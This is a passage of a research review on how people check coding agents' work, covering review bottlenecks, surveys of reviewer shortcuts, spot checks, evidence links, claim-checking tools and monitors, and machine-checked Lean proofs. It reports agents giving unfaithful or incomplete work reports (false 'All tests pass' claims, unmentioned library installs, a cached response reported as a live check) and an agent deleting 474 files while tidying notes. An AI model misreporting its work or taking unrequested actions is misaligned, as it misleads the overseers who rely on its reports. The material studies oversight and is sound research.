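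Approval can take much longer even when each review takes only slightly more work. In the November version, the wait for a reviewer grew by 59.9%, and the time from the start of the review to approval grew by 58.5%. The researchers estimate that total review work rose by only 43.4%, while the number of pull requests rose by 35.7%. That works out to about 6% more work per pull request. If the two figures are comparable, nobody was reviewing the pull request for most of the extra time between opening and approval.

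The time spent on review at each checkpoint may therefore have stayed nearly flat while the total rose, because there were more checkpoints. A summary that keeps every review at 15 minutes doesn't prevent a queue if the number of reviews grows faster than the time people have for them. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton about a project where only one senior engineer could approve changes and looked at the junior's work about once a week, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the study. A clearer summary would do little to shorten the wait between those reviews.

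Adding reviewers quickly is also hard. People who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of reviews, according to Woodruff, and people still did most of the reviewing even though 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, which is some evidence that reviewers were not letting more errors through. However, unnoticed bugs go unreported, and the data do not cover outages.

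### How much a bottleneck limits the gains

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but releases (packaged versions that people can install) by only 20%.

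The researchers explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How much extra code helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The estimate that best fits the data is 0.25, which is close to that extreme. For a single stage that gives equal weight to code and human effort, the formula is

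output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent comes from the elasticity, since 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. The example assumes equal weights, and each quantity starts at 1.

| Code | Effective human effort | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.42 |

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and multiplying the code by ten raises output by only 26%. But if a better summary made each hour of human effort 20% more effective, doubling the code would raise output by 42%, so companies have a good reason to care about how easy agents' work is to review.

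However, the formula has no term for errors, so output would rise in the same way if reviewers skipped necessary checks because of the summary.

"Human effort" in the model includes deciding what to build, combining changes and preparing releases, as well as reading. Demirer and colleagues infer the bottleneck from how the gains shrink between stages, and they did not measure how long reviewers spent on each change. Chen and Stratton provide more direct evidence that review is part of the problem.

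Neither study isolates the effect of summaries. When a company adopts an agent, it gets more code, code of a different quality and agent-written descriptions all at once, and it may also change its approval rules. One engineer interviewed by Chen and Stratton worked at a company that began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after outages. Review times rose by 56% with all of these changes together, and they might have risen by more or less without the descriptions. A researcher could isolate the effect of the descriptions by applying the same method to the dates on which firms already using agents turned them on.

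### Change size and run length

Larger pull requests don't seem to explain much of the slowdown that Chen and Stratton found. If lines of code rose by 44% and pull requests by 36%, the average pull request grew by about 6%, and the August figures give almost the same result. Pipeline Mag describes pull request size as flat and reports that requests for changes nearly doubled, which suggests that the code was worse or the reviewers stricter. Jellyfish found in earlier research that AI-assisted pull requests contained 18% more code on average, but that may be because people choose to use AI for larger tasks.

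Data from another analytics company, Faros AI, show a much larger change in size. The average pull request grew by 154% and review time by 91%, according to *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. Taken at face value, these figures imply that review time per changed line fell by about a quarter (1.91 ÷ 2.54 ≈ 0.75). Reviewers may have read less carefully, or the extra lines may have been repetitive and easy to check. Much of the review time may also have been waiting, which has little to do with the number of lines.

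In 2026, Faros reported that median review time was up 441% at high levels of AI use, and that 31% more pull requests were merged without any human review, according to NetForemost's *The bottleneck didn't disappear. It just changed its address*. The increase in unreviewed pull requests could explain part of the increase in median review time. Suppose a team has six easy changes that take ten minutes each to review and five hard ones that take an hour each. The median is ten minutes. If the team stops reviewing four of the easy changes, the median for the remaining seven rises to an hour, even though no individual review takes longer.

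None of these sources relates review time to the length of the agent run. The size of the change is a poor substitute for run length, since a long run can end in a small diff. According to Ogenrwot and Businge, agents' accepted pull requests tended to change fewer lines and files than people's, so their data mostly cover fairly small changes. The records needed to study run length may now exist, because GitHub links each of Copilot's commits to the session log. A researcher could count the actions behind each pull request and check whether reviews of similarly sized changes take longer, or miss more defects, when the run was longer.

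## Interviews and surveys on how developers rely on summaries

Researchers have also asked developers what they read when they review an agent's work. Most say they rarely look at the log and often don't read all the code. Self-reports are a less reliable way to find out whether developers read less as they get used to agents, or whether they miss more errors as a result, because few people keep track of their own habits and they can't report errors they didn't notice.

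### Four shortcuts for reviewing finished work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All used coding agents at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative. They did most of their checking after the agent finished, and the researchers identified four shortcuts that made this checking quicker.

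Some developers judged the work by the plan. They had often spent a lot of effort agreeing on it with the agent, and then assumed the agent had followed it. One said that criticising every step wasn't practical at the speed they had to work. Another looked at the plan and the result and didn't care what the agent did in between. But Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents often depart from their plans. A plan also can't include a decision the agent made because of something it discovered later, such as installing the new library in the invoice example.

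Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, because a failed test is much easier to spot than a fault in the code. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to look at the code. Several pointed out that this works only if the tests are good. Tests also can't detect some faults, such as the agent's push to the wrong branch after 225 tests had passed.

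The developers had too much material to check in full, so they skimmed the code, the agent's explanations and its summary of the changes for anything odd. Before saving any code, one developer looked down the list of functions and questioned any that seemed unnecessary. The same developer compared the agent's work with its stated reasoning and closing summary. This can expose an obvious contradiction, but the agent wrote both the reasoning and the summary, so a mistaken belief could easily appear in both. Another developer had the agent summarize a large pull request as a diagram of how data moved through it.

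Some developers trusted the agent when they didn't know enough to check it. One accepted its use of an unfamiliar library. Another released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". A third gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when the answers were similar, although two agents can make the same mistake.

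One developer, however, read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues would make decisions that depended on knowing exactly how it behaved. Others were careful with established systems but let agents run freely on prototypes.

The interviews are good evidence that experienced developers use plans, test results and summaries instead of code and logs. They can't show how common this is, since 12 of the 17 participants worked for the researchers' employer, Microsoft. On production code, the agents typically ran for a minute or less, so developers were taking shortcuts even when the log was probably short. Dhanorkar and colleagues did not measure whether the shortcuts made anyone miss an error.

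### How common partial reading is

Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, produced by the publisher LeadDev and sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In the survey, 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, manual review evidently often means reading enough to get the gist, since 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

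CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, benefits if companies believe their reviewers can't keep up, so the figures on overload deserve some caution. The 82% figure helps its case less. None of these figures is specifically about summaries, since a reviewer can learn the intent of a change from its description, the original request or a skim of the code.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* has a much larger sample, with 2,590 respondents at one large software company in July and August 2026. About 9% of the people contacted took part. Of the 825 who compared the pace and volume of reviews with the time before AI-written code, 56% found it harder to keep up and 22% found it easier. Smaller groups answered more detailed questions:

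| Compared with before AI-written code | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The code looked correct but was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked context I needed | 20% | 47% |
| The author could not explain a change when asked | 49% | 26% |

The last two rows suggest that descriptions have improved while authors' understanding has declined. A clear description used to be some evidence that its author understood the change. If an agent wrote the description, the reviewer can no longer assume that anyone understands the change.

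The most direct figure on summaries also comes from the survey, where 79% of the 996 people who used AI in their reviews used it to understand a pull request or guide their reading. In interviews, developers described asking the model for summaries, line-by-line walkthroughs and answers to specific questions. Some of that 79% will have read the code more carefully as a result, so the figure doesn't show how many people replaced reading with a summary.

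After using an AI review, 46% of respondents worried at least half the time that they hadn't examined the change closely enough themselves. Of the four most serious problems with AI review, overreliance was the only one for which developers offered no helpful remedy. The 46% figure measures worry rather than missed errors, and developers who worry may go back and check.

### What reviewers want before they approve

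In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Of these practitioners, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests.

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Working through the critical cases myself is what most often satisfies me | 28.5% | 55.2% |
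| I block approval if something important remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Unclear ownership makes me stop and ask for more information | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Overall, 61% wanted more evidence for AI-written changes. They were less willing to accept test coverage as enough, and more often ran the code or rewrote part of the logic to check it. This seems to conflict with the interviews, in which developers treated passing tests as a guarantee. One reason may be that interviewees mostly checked work they had delegated themselves, so they already knew its purpose, while a reviewer of someone else's pull request also has to work out what the change is for.

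Developers may also apply a looser standard than they describe. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. Labelling the revision as human-written or AI-written had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. The experiment tested single revisions rather than whole pull requests, but it is still a good reason not to assume that developers are as careful as they say.

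If reviewers do want to reason through the critical cases themselves, a work report could help by listing the ones the agent tried. Reviewers who read "I tried a name with an accent, an empty name and two customers with the same name" can think about those cases and more easily notice that the agent never tried a name in Chinese characters, whereas "All tests pass" gives them only a conclusion.

### Fading attention within one task

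Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four engineers use a coding agent called Cline to write a short script that would find a spreadsheet containing a "dashboard" sheet and copy some of its data to a new file. Three read the agent's plan and questions carefully, and the fourth skimmed them. Once Cline started working, two looked away from the screen. Another saw the output and made the remark that became the paper's title. At the end, the engineers mostly checked whether the new spreadsheet looked right.

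The engineers then answered questions without looking back at the code. None could say how many functions the script had, and only two understood what the first one did. They had absorbed little of the process, although a reviewer seldom needs to know the number of functions. One engineer noticed inconsistencies in the output and had the agent correct them. Catalan and colleagues therefore give an example of people checking the result instead of the process, but no evidence that this led them to accept a faulty script.

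A decline over one task also doesn't show that reliance grows with experience. The engineers may have concentrated on the plan because a misunderstanding is easiest to correct before the agent has written any code, and they might still do so after many more tasks.

### The same reviewers over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined whether reviewers' habits change by comparing the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. It covered 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub between January and July 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. Just over half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest didn't change.

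Reviewers also left fewer comments on lines of code, averaging 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews and 0.79 in the latest tenth. The pull requests had not become smaller, and reviewers had not become more lenient overall. In the same projects, approval of agents' work rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of people's work fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

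Yu and colleagues think habituation, in which reviewers get used to approving and inspect less, fits this pattern better than a justified increase in trust. They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust agents would approve more but inspect as closely as before. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because a reviewer who reads good code carefully has little to say about it. Better code would therefore produce more approvals and fewer comments. The agents received updates during those months, so their code may have improved, and the researchers had no measure of code quality.

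*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a second paper on the same reviewers, weakens the case for habituation. It examined 10,104 of their comments for signs of declining effort, such as a narrower vocabulary, fewer references to specific code or fewer requests for action, and found no steady trend towards any of them. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the earliest tenth and 17.5 in the latest. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but those were about as detailed as before. This can't settle the question either, because a reviewer who approves a change without reading it leaves no comment to analyse.

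A language model could detect changes in each reviewer's comments over time. But the changes went in different directions for different reviewers, and they could have come from new subjects as easily as from less care.

Neither paper recorded whether reviewers read the description, the diff or the log, so growing reliance on summaries is still an inference from the measured growth in approval of agents' code. A company could test this inference by recording how often each reviewer opens the session log or expands a file in the diff, and checking whether this falls over several months. It would also need to plant an occasional known fault to learn whether reviewers who open fewer logs and files catch fewer faults.

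### The case for reading selectively

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. They draw on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, in which people with limited time and knowledge look for a good enough choice instead of the best one. An agent can produce far more than anyone can examine, so a developer who read each change in full would have to leave others unreviewed or waiting.

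Suppose a reviewer has four hours for 16 changes, four of which contain one serious fault each. A full reading takes an hour and catches 80% of the faults in the changes it covers, while a quick check takes 15 minutes and catches 50%. The reviewer has time to fully read only four changes, which contain one fault on average, and would catch an average of 0.8 faults. Quickly checking all 16 would catch an average of two. If unread changes go into use without review, quick checks let fewer faults through as long as they catch more than 20% of them.

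Reading selectively could do better still. If the reviewer could identify four changes that contained three of the four faults, reading those in full would catch 2.4 faults. But in the LeadDev survey, 68% said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. An agent's summary could point out those changes, but it could also make a risky change sound routine.

Developers can also check an agent's work at points during a long run. For *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents before building an agent that learns when to ask for approval. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two preferred to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. The respondents' most common worries were subtle bugs that pass review (13 people) and losing their own understanding of the code (12). The sample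 is small, and the survey measured preferences rather than results.

Still, the cost model gives some support to reviewing at milestones. Reviewing the 1,600-action run after every 200 actions takes two hours instead of 15 minutes, but each summary then has room for all four decisions in its part of the run. The extra 105 minutes would avoid the entire 28-hour expected loss. Waiting for the agent to report something risky would take less time, but it works only if the agent recognises the risk.

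Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are more worried about shortcuts, although Passi also co-wrote the interview study. They accept that shortcuts are practical, but point to research in which people mistook fluent writing or the presence of citations for accuracy. They also argue that interactions that feel helpful can weaken the scepticism that oversight needs. The small experiments in which reviewers became more confident without finding more errors fit this concern, but none of them followed reviewers for long.

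The disagreement is largely about how many faults the shortcuts catch, which developers can't easily judge. If a quick check caught only 10% of faults in the example above, it would be worse than reading four changes in full, but the reviewer would notice little difference. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, report somewhat reassuring results from one company, where human reviews increasingly ended in approval without comment while reverts and later fixes stayed flat. Only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations tracked faults that reach users, so most companies couldn't make even that comparison for those faults.

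Limited attention also justifies some shortcuts better than others. Checking a prototype lightly makes sense because a mistake would do little harm. Trusting an agent because the code is unfamiliar also saves time, but the developer then does the least checking on code where they are most likely to miss a mistake. For important work, asking a colleague who knows the language would probably be better.

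## Ways of checking a summary and what they cost

The simplest way to check a summary without reading the whole run is to pick a few of its claims and look them up in the run's log. This takes about the same time however long the run was. It only catches errors in the claims the reviewer picks, so it can't catch an error that doesn't affect any claim in the summary.

### Spot checks

Suppose 10% of the claims in an agent's reports are false and a reviewer checks five at random. Each check has a 90% chance of landing on a true claim, so all five do with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%. The reviewer finds at least one false claim the other 41% of the time. The general formula is

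chance of finding one = 1 − (1 − share of false claims)^(number of checks)

Raising the chance to 90% takes 22 checks, or about an hour and a half at the four minutes per check assumed in the cost model.

The formula doesn't include the report's length, so spot checks are attractive for long runs. But they are better for deciding whether to trust a report than for correcting it. If five of a report's 50 claims are false, a reviewer who checks five claims will find an average of 0.5 false ones and miss the other 4.5. A reviewer who finds a false claim should probably check all the remaining claims.

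Spot checks also often miss rare errors. If only one claim in a report is false, checking five claims at random finds it half the time when the report has ten claims and a tenth of the time when it has 50.

Randomly checking actions in the log can reveal one that the summary omits, which checking the summary's claims cannot, but a small sample will probably miss it. If one of the 59 actions in a typical session was harmful, five random checks find it about 8% of the time. In a run of 600 actions, they find it less than 1% of the time. For an even chance of finding it, the reviewer has to read half the log, which takes about seven minutes for 59 actions and 75 minutes for 600.

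A program can list every command that deletes files or overwrites shared history. In SWE-chat, about one action in 310 was such a command. At that rate, a run of 1,600 actions would contain about five, and a reviewer could read them all. In the invoice example, though, the list would miss the new library and the payments tests that the agent never reran.

### An agent that deleted 474 files

In *What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files* (2026), the blogger Rajiv describes asking an agent to tidy a folder of personal notes. The agent gathered the bookmarks into a table and deleted 474 files, though copies remained in Git. It reported what the files had contained and which few it had kept. Rajiv counted the deletions, opened four of the kept files and compared about eight rows of the table with the original notes, and everything matched.

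The table was missing 196 web addresses because the conversion had taken only the first address from each note, and 90 notes contained more than one. Later that night, a separately written program found the missing addresses, and the table grew from 723 rows to 919.

All the rows Rajiv checked came from notes with a single link, which the faulty conversion handled correctly. Reading those rows more carefully would not have helped, and neither would checking other rows, because a missing address has no row. Sampling the notes would have worked better. If each of the 723 rows came from a different note, about one note in eight had extra links, and a random sample of eight notes would have included at least one of these about two-thirds of the time. The reviewer would then have needed to look for every link in each sampled note, not just the one in the table.

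A program that compares all the notes with the table would do better still, but someone has to decide what it should compare. Rajiv built an exercise with five invented notes to show how simple counts can miss errors. One faulty table has the right number of rows but a wrong address in one of them. Another has every address but is missing a sentence telling visitors to use the covered entrance when it rains. The checking program catches both errors because Rajiv put the complete expected result in a separate file. If he had used the converter to generate that file, a converter that ignored second links would have left them out of both the file and the table, and the comparison would not have shown the error.

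Rajiv had also started eight agents that night, each converting a different project to the same file format. All eight finished and reported success, but none updated the shared tracking document to include all eight results. A reviewer could have confirmed every claim in the eight reports without discovering this.

### Links from claims to evidence

An evidence link is a pointer from a claim in a summary to the logged action or output that supports it. Links mainly save the reviewer from searching the log. If they cut each check from four minutes to one, a reviewer can check 20 claims in the time that five used to take. If 10% of claims are false, the chance of finding at least one false claim then rises from 41% to 88%.

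*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that adds links to a session without relying on the working agent to report them. Software first copies the messages, commands and outputs into records. A model then groups the records into steps and the steps into phases, such as inspecting files or checking results, and connects them with labelled arrows. A "supports" arrow runs from a piece of evidence to the claim it justifies, and a "checked by" arrow runs from a change to the test that examined it. The reviewer can start from a claim and follow the arrows back to the original output.

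In one of the two examples, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a library for analysing networks. The function finds a shortest path that visits certain points in a given order. After the function passed its tests, the agent looked up how the library treats missing points, added a safeguard with its own test, and ran the tests again. In its final message, the agent reported only one passing run. The graph showed which behaviour each run had tested and that the agent had added the safeguard later. A diff would have shown only the finished function.

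An outcome claim has to link to the check that established the outcome. In the invoice example, if "The export now keeps customers with accented names" links to the edited function, the reviewer can confirm that the agent changed the function, but not that the change worked. A link to the last run of the throwaway script would show the names in the output. If the agent never ran such a check, it has nothing suitable to link to, and the reviewer can see that the claim is only a prediction.

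*VeriCUA* (2026), a system for checking agents that operate computers, similarly treats an agent's completion message as "asserted" evidence, which can suggest where to look but is not enough by itself to mark a requirement as met. A screenshot of edited text shows what was on the screen, but a person or program has to read the file to find out whether the agent saved the edit. If the evidence is inconclusive, the requirement stays "unknown".

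Some claims can't be checked against even a perfect log. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) rules out using evidence from the record to confirm or refute a claim that requires evidence from the world. For example, a log may show that a deployment command succeeded at noon, but only a fresh check can show which version is running now. Yang and colleagues recommend that an outcome claim name the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything the agent has not yet verified. This adds a sentence or two to the report, but it could keep the reviewer from relying on a successful check of the wrong version.

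Checking a claim that something did not happen requires searching the whole log. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes software that looks for a reported event in the log entries cited for it, but searches all recorded tool calls to confirm that something did not happen. Software can quickly confirm that an agent never opened a customer database, for example, but a person would find the search extremely tedious.

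LEDGER's copied records are reliable, but its arrows are a model's interpretation. Kim and colleagues warn that the arrows can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original records visible. They did not measure whether reviewers worked faster or caught more errors. In the experiments with web agents, reviewers became more confident when each requirement linked to its evidence, but they did not reject more wrong answers.

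### Checking every claim automatically

A reviewer can have a model compare the report with the log, then check only the claims the model flags instead of following every link. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to do this, using their categories of false claim to guide GPT-6 Astra. The tool reads the full report and the log of the work that preceded it, picks out the checkable claims, judges whether each is faithful and quotes its evidence. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

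They tested both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 real reports. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really were unfaithful, which was 90.93% for FaithDetector. Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the tool flagged, which was 86.98%. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This gives 88.91% for unfaithful claims, and the same calculation gives 97.21% for faithful ones. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, which was 93.06% for FaithDetector and 80.42% for the simple request. It weights faithful and unfaithful claims equally, even though unfaithful claims are much rarer. A tool that labeled every claim faithful would be right about 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 44%.

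The published rates also make it possible to work out roughly how many claims each method got wrong:

| Result | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims flagged by mistake | 42 | 78 |

FaithDetector flagged an average of 1.1 claims per report. At four minutes per claim, a reviewer could check those in less than five minutes, compared with 23 minutes for all the claims in an average report. About 3% of the unflagged claims would be false, compared with about 21% of all claims. A reviewer who accepted everything the tool didn't flag would accept one false claim for every six or seven reports.

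Some of the tool's mistakes came from applying a stricter standard than the researchers did. For example, it flagged the claim about the file created by installing packages, which the researchers had accepted. Such flags might annoy a reviewer, but they take little time to dismiss.

These results come from public projects, and the published scores don't separate short runs from long ones. Yang and colleagues warn that their labels may contain some of the same errors as the tool. They have not yet tested whether reviewers make better decisions with it.

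FaithDetector tests the claims in a report but cannot find what the report leaves out. In the invoice example, it should flag "All tests pass", but it would miss the new library because the report never mentions it. If the agent deleted the claim about the tests, FaithDetector would have nothing left to flag, even though the report would still omit the library. Rewarding agents for getting fewer flags could therefore lead to vaguer reports. To guard against this, Yang and colleagues suggest scoring overstated, accurate and overly hedged versions of the same report and checking that the accurate one scores best.

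### Finding decisions that the report omits

Sun and colleagues built monitors that look for consequential decisions in the record of the work, whether or not the agent reported them. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, includes the 100 decisions from real sessions that users later objected to and the 500 small changes that existing tests failed to catch. It also includes 100 task descriptions from which the researchers removed 484 requirements, to test whether the monitor can find important behaviour in the code that the shortened descriptions don't mention.

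A monitor is a language model, and a long log can bury the evidence it needs. The researchers therefore wrote an ordinary program that arranges the log into what they call an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. For a coding session, the program works in three steps:

1. It splits the session into pieces of evidence. Each paragraph written by the agent is one piece, and each command with its result is another.
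2. It uses identifiers and reply links in the log to group each user request with the actions and responses that followed from it.
3. It gathers the groups that belong to the same task, keeps them in order and connects a task to any earlier task that it explicitly refers to.

Building the graph doesn't involve a language model, so this stage can't invent or reword an action. The monitor then reads the arranged evidence, describes the decision that the user most needs to check and cites one or two items to support its description. For the invoice task, the graph would place the request, the fourteen actions and the closing message together, so a monitor would have a good chance of noticing that the agent had installed a library and never mentioned it.

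In the 100 real sessions, all eight models tested found the right evidence more often with the graph than with the original log. The average rose from 50.5% of sessions to 56.4%, and the best result was 61%. The average score for describing the right decision rose from 0.42 to 0.47 out of 1. These gains are useful for a program that needs no training, but the models still often missed the right evidence.

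The researchers examined the remaining failures for three models. Each model failed on 55 to 66 of the 100 decisions, depending on which of two judges scored the answers. In every failure, the graph had given the monitor the relevant events, but the model failed to recognise or fully explain what mattered. Retrieving more of the log would therefore not have fixed the problem.

A monitor can also waste the reviewer's time. In a separate test, the researchers mixed 50 real sessions that contained a decision worth raising with 50 that did not. The results with the graph were:

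| Monitor | Sessions correctly flagged | Sessions flagged unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

The graph also cut GLM-5.3's unnecessary flags from 36% to 16% and helped it catch slightly more of the real decisions. Suppose ten sessions in 100 contain a decision worth raising. With GLM-5.3, a reviewer would look at about 20 sessions and miss between four and five of the ten decisions. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the reviewer would miss fewer than one but would have to look at 85 sessions.

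In the main test, the monitor identified only one decision per session. This keeps the review short, but in a run with 32 consequential decisions, the reviewer would have to find the other 31 another way.

Sun and colleagues also connected the graph to Codex so that the agent would review its own work before carrying out a plan and before reporting. They ran five research tasks once with this review and once without it. In one task, the agent had to confirm that a program could reach an outside service. Without the review, it reported that the check had passed. With the review, it found that the program had reused a saved response and made no live request, and it told the user that the connection was still unverified. The correction took none of the user's time, but five pairs of runs are too few to show how often this would work.

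### Expert criteria for many similar runs

An expert who reviews many similar runs can tell the software what to look for before it reads any of them. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, a keynote abstract from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes one such method, Automated Information Triage. It is meant for evaluations of what agents can do on long tasks, where the logs are too large for experts to review consistently.

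Experts first decide what the evaluation should establish, what counts as success, which milestones and files to expect, and how to judge them. Software then scans the logs and files, and a model adds judgements. The reviewer gets an account of the run, a list of key decision points and links to the sources. Because the experts chose the milestones in advance, the reviewer can notice when one is missing, which is difficult with a report that just leaves it out.

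Setting review criteria in advance saves time only if the expert can reuse them. If an expert needs six hours to set the criteria and 20 minutes to review each run, checking a single run of 1,600 actions takes about as long as reading its log. Over 30 runs with the same criteria, the average is 32 minutes per run.

The abstract gives no figures for time saved or errors caught. It lists as open questions whether the software's signals are valid, how well they transfer to other tasks, and where help for a reviewer ends and automated judgement begins. If the software selects the wrong decision points, an expert may review all of them carefully and still miss the error.

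### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a program can sometimes check the entire result, so reviewers can skip almost everything the agents wrote. Lean is a programming language in which people or agents can write proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps and a few basic assumptions called axioms, regardless of how confident the agent's closing message is.

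The Fermat proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. At ten lines a minute, one person would need almost eleven years of full-time work to read it. But people wrote only the line stating the goal, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. A mathematician can check that line in a few minutes. If the statement is right and Lean's kernel accepts the proof, it doesn't matter how many mistakes the agents made along the way.

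The team still had to make sure that the computer had checked the whole proof. The agents' platform, Prove2Me, checked each theorem separately, assuming that the theorems it depended on were correct. When a colleague asked whether the work was finished, an agent replied that the accurate description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". This is a good example of an outcome claim that goes no further than its evidence.

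The team then recompiled all the theorems outside the platform and built them into a single project. The build would have failed if the project contained a gap or an extra axiom. Another tool confirmed that the proof established exactly the intended statement, and a second, independently written kernel also accepted it. Using a second kernel is sensible because proof checkers have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since patched, that let Lean accept a nonsensical proof. A complete build takes nearly six hours on 96 processor cores but needs no human supervision.

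Checking the final statement is enough only for someone who wants the final theorem. Some intermediate results have famous names, such as Ribet's theorem, but the agents proved only the special cases they needed. A mathematician who relied on the name could assume a much stronger result than the one in the file, so anyone who reuses an intermediate theorem has to read its exact statement.

People may also want to understand a proof they already know is correct, and the kernel can't do that part of the review. Anthropic does not think a machine-checked proof should replace an explanation people can follow. It says that when Claude found a new result in number theory, two of the company's mathematicians studied it to understand what was new and how it related to earlier work, while another colleague worked with Claude on a Lean version.

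Axiom Math's project, on the classification of finite simple groups, was larger still. These groups are the building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents that produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. One person reading ten lines a minute would need about 36 working years to read them all.

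The final statement takes more work to check than that of Fermat's Last Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) divides the finite simple groups into 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups, and three families: cyclic groups of prime order, alternating groups and groups of Lie type. A reviewer must check that the Lean definition of each of these terms matches its mathematical meaning. If one definition were too broad, the kernel could accept a correct proof of a weaker theorem. The definitions are still a tiny part of the 43.1 million lines.

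People also had to help when the work exposed a problem in the published proof of one major step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The agents had started from a blueprint of the argument. *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that the system found 34 major deviations in the original proofs and that the group theorists Lyons and Solomon worked with the team to repair the main gap. The experts could therefore work on the faulty step instead of searching thousands of pages for the problem.

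Other projects have also relied on people for these decisions. In a forum discussion of an earlier AI-written formalization (Topaz, Litt and Poiroux, 2025), Poiroux said that people had manually checked the critical Lean statements. A team at Tsinghua University has been formalizing parts of the same classification with a system that stops at doubtful material and hands it to a person, according to the Chinese science news report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026).

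Most work that people give to agents has no equally exact goal. Someone could write a formal requirement that every customer in the shop's database appear in the invoice export, and a program might be able to prove that the code meets it. But the proof would not cover the payments code or the library missing from other machines unless the requirement included them.

### Reviewer time as runs get longer

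The table compares the methods under the cost model's assumptions. The summary has one claim for each consequential decision, so it has eight claims after 400 actions and 32 after 1,600. Checking a claim takes four minutes, or one minute with an evidence link, and reading a logged action takes 15 seconds. The times do not include setting up the tools.

| What the reviewer does | 400 actions | 1,600 actions | What can still go unnoticed |
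|---|---|---|---|
| Checks five claims at random | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | Omissions and most unchecked false claims |
| Reads a random half of the log | 50 minutes | 200 minutes | A single bad action, half the time |
| Follows a link for every claim | 8 minutes | 32 minutes | Omissions and misleading evidence |
| Checks the claims that FaithDetector flags | 6 minutes | 25 minutes | Omissions and about 13% of false claims |
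| Checks one decision chosen by a monitor | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | Every other decision |
| Reads the statement behind a machine-checked proof | depends on the statement | the same | Anything the statement leaves out |

Checking five claims takes the same time for both runs, but is less likely to catch a false claim in the longer one. If one claim is false, the reviewer has a 63% chance of finding it among the shorter run's eight claims and a 16% chance among the longer run's 32. Checking 20 of the 32 would raise that chance to 63% but take 80 minutes.

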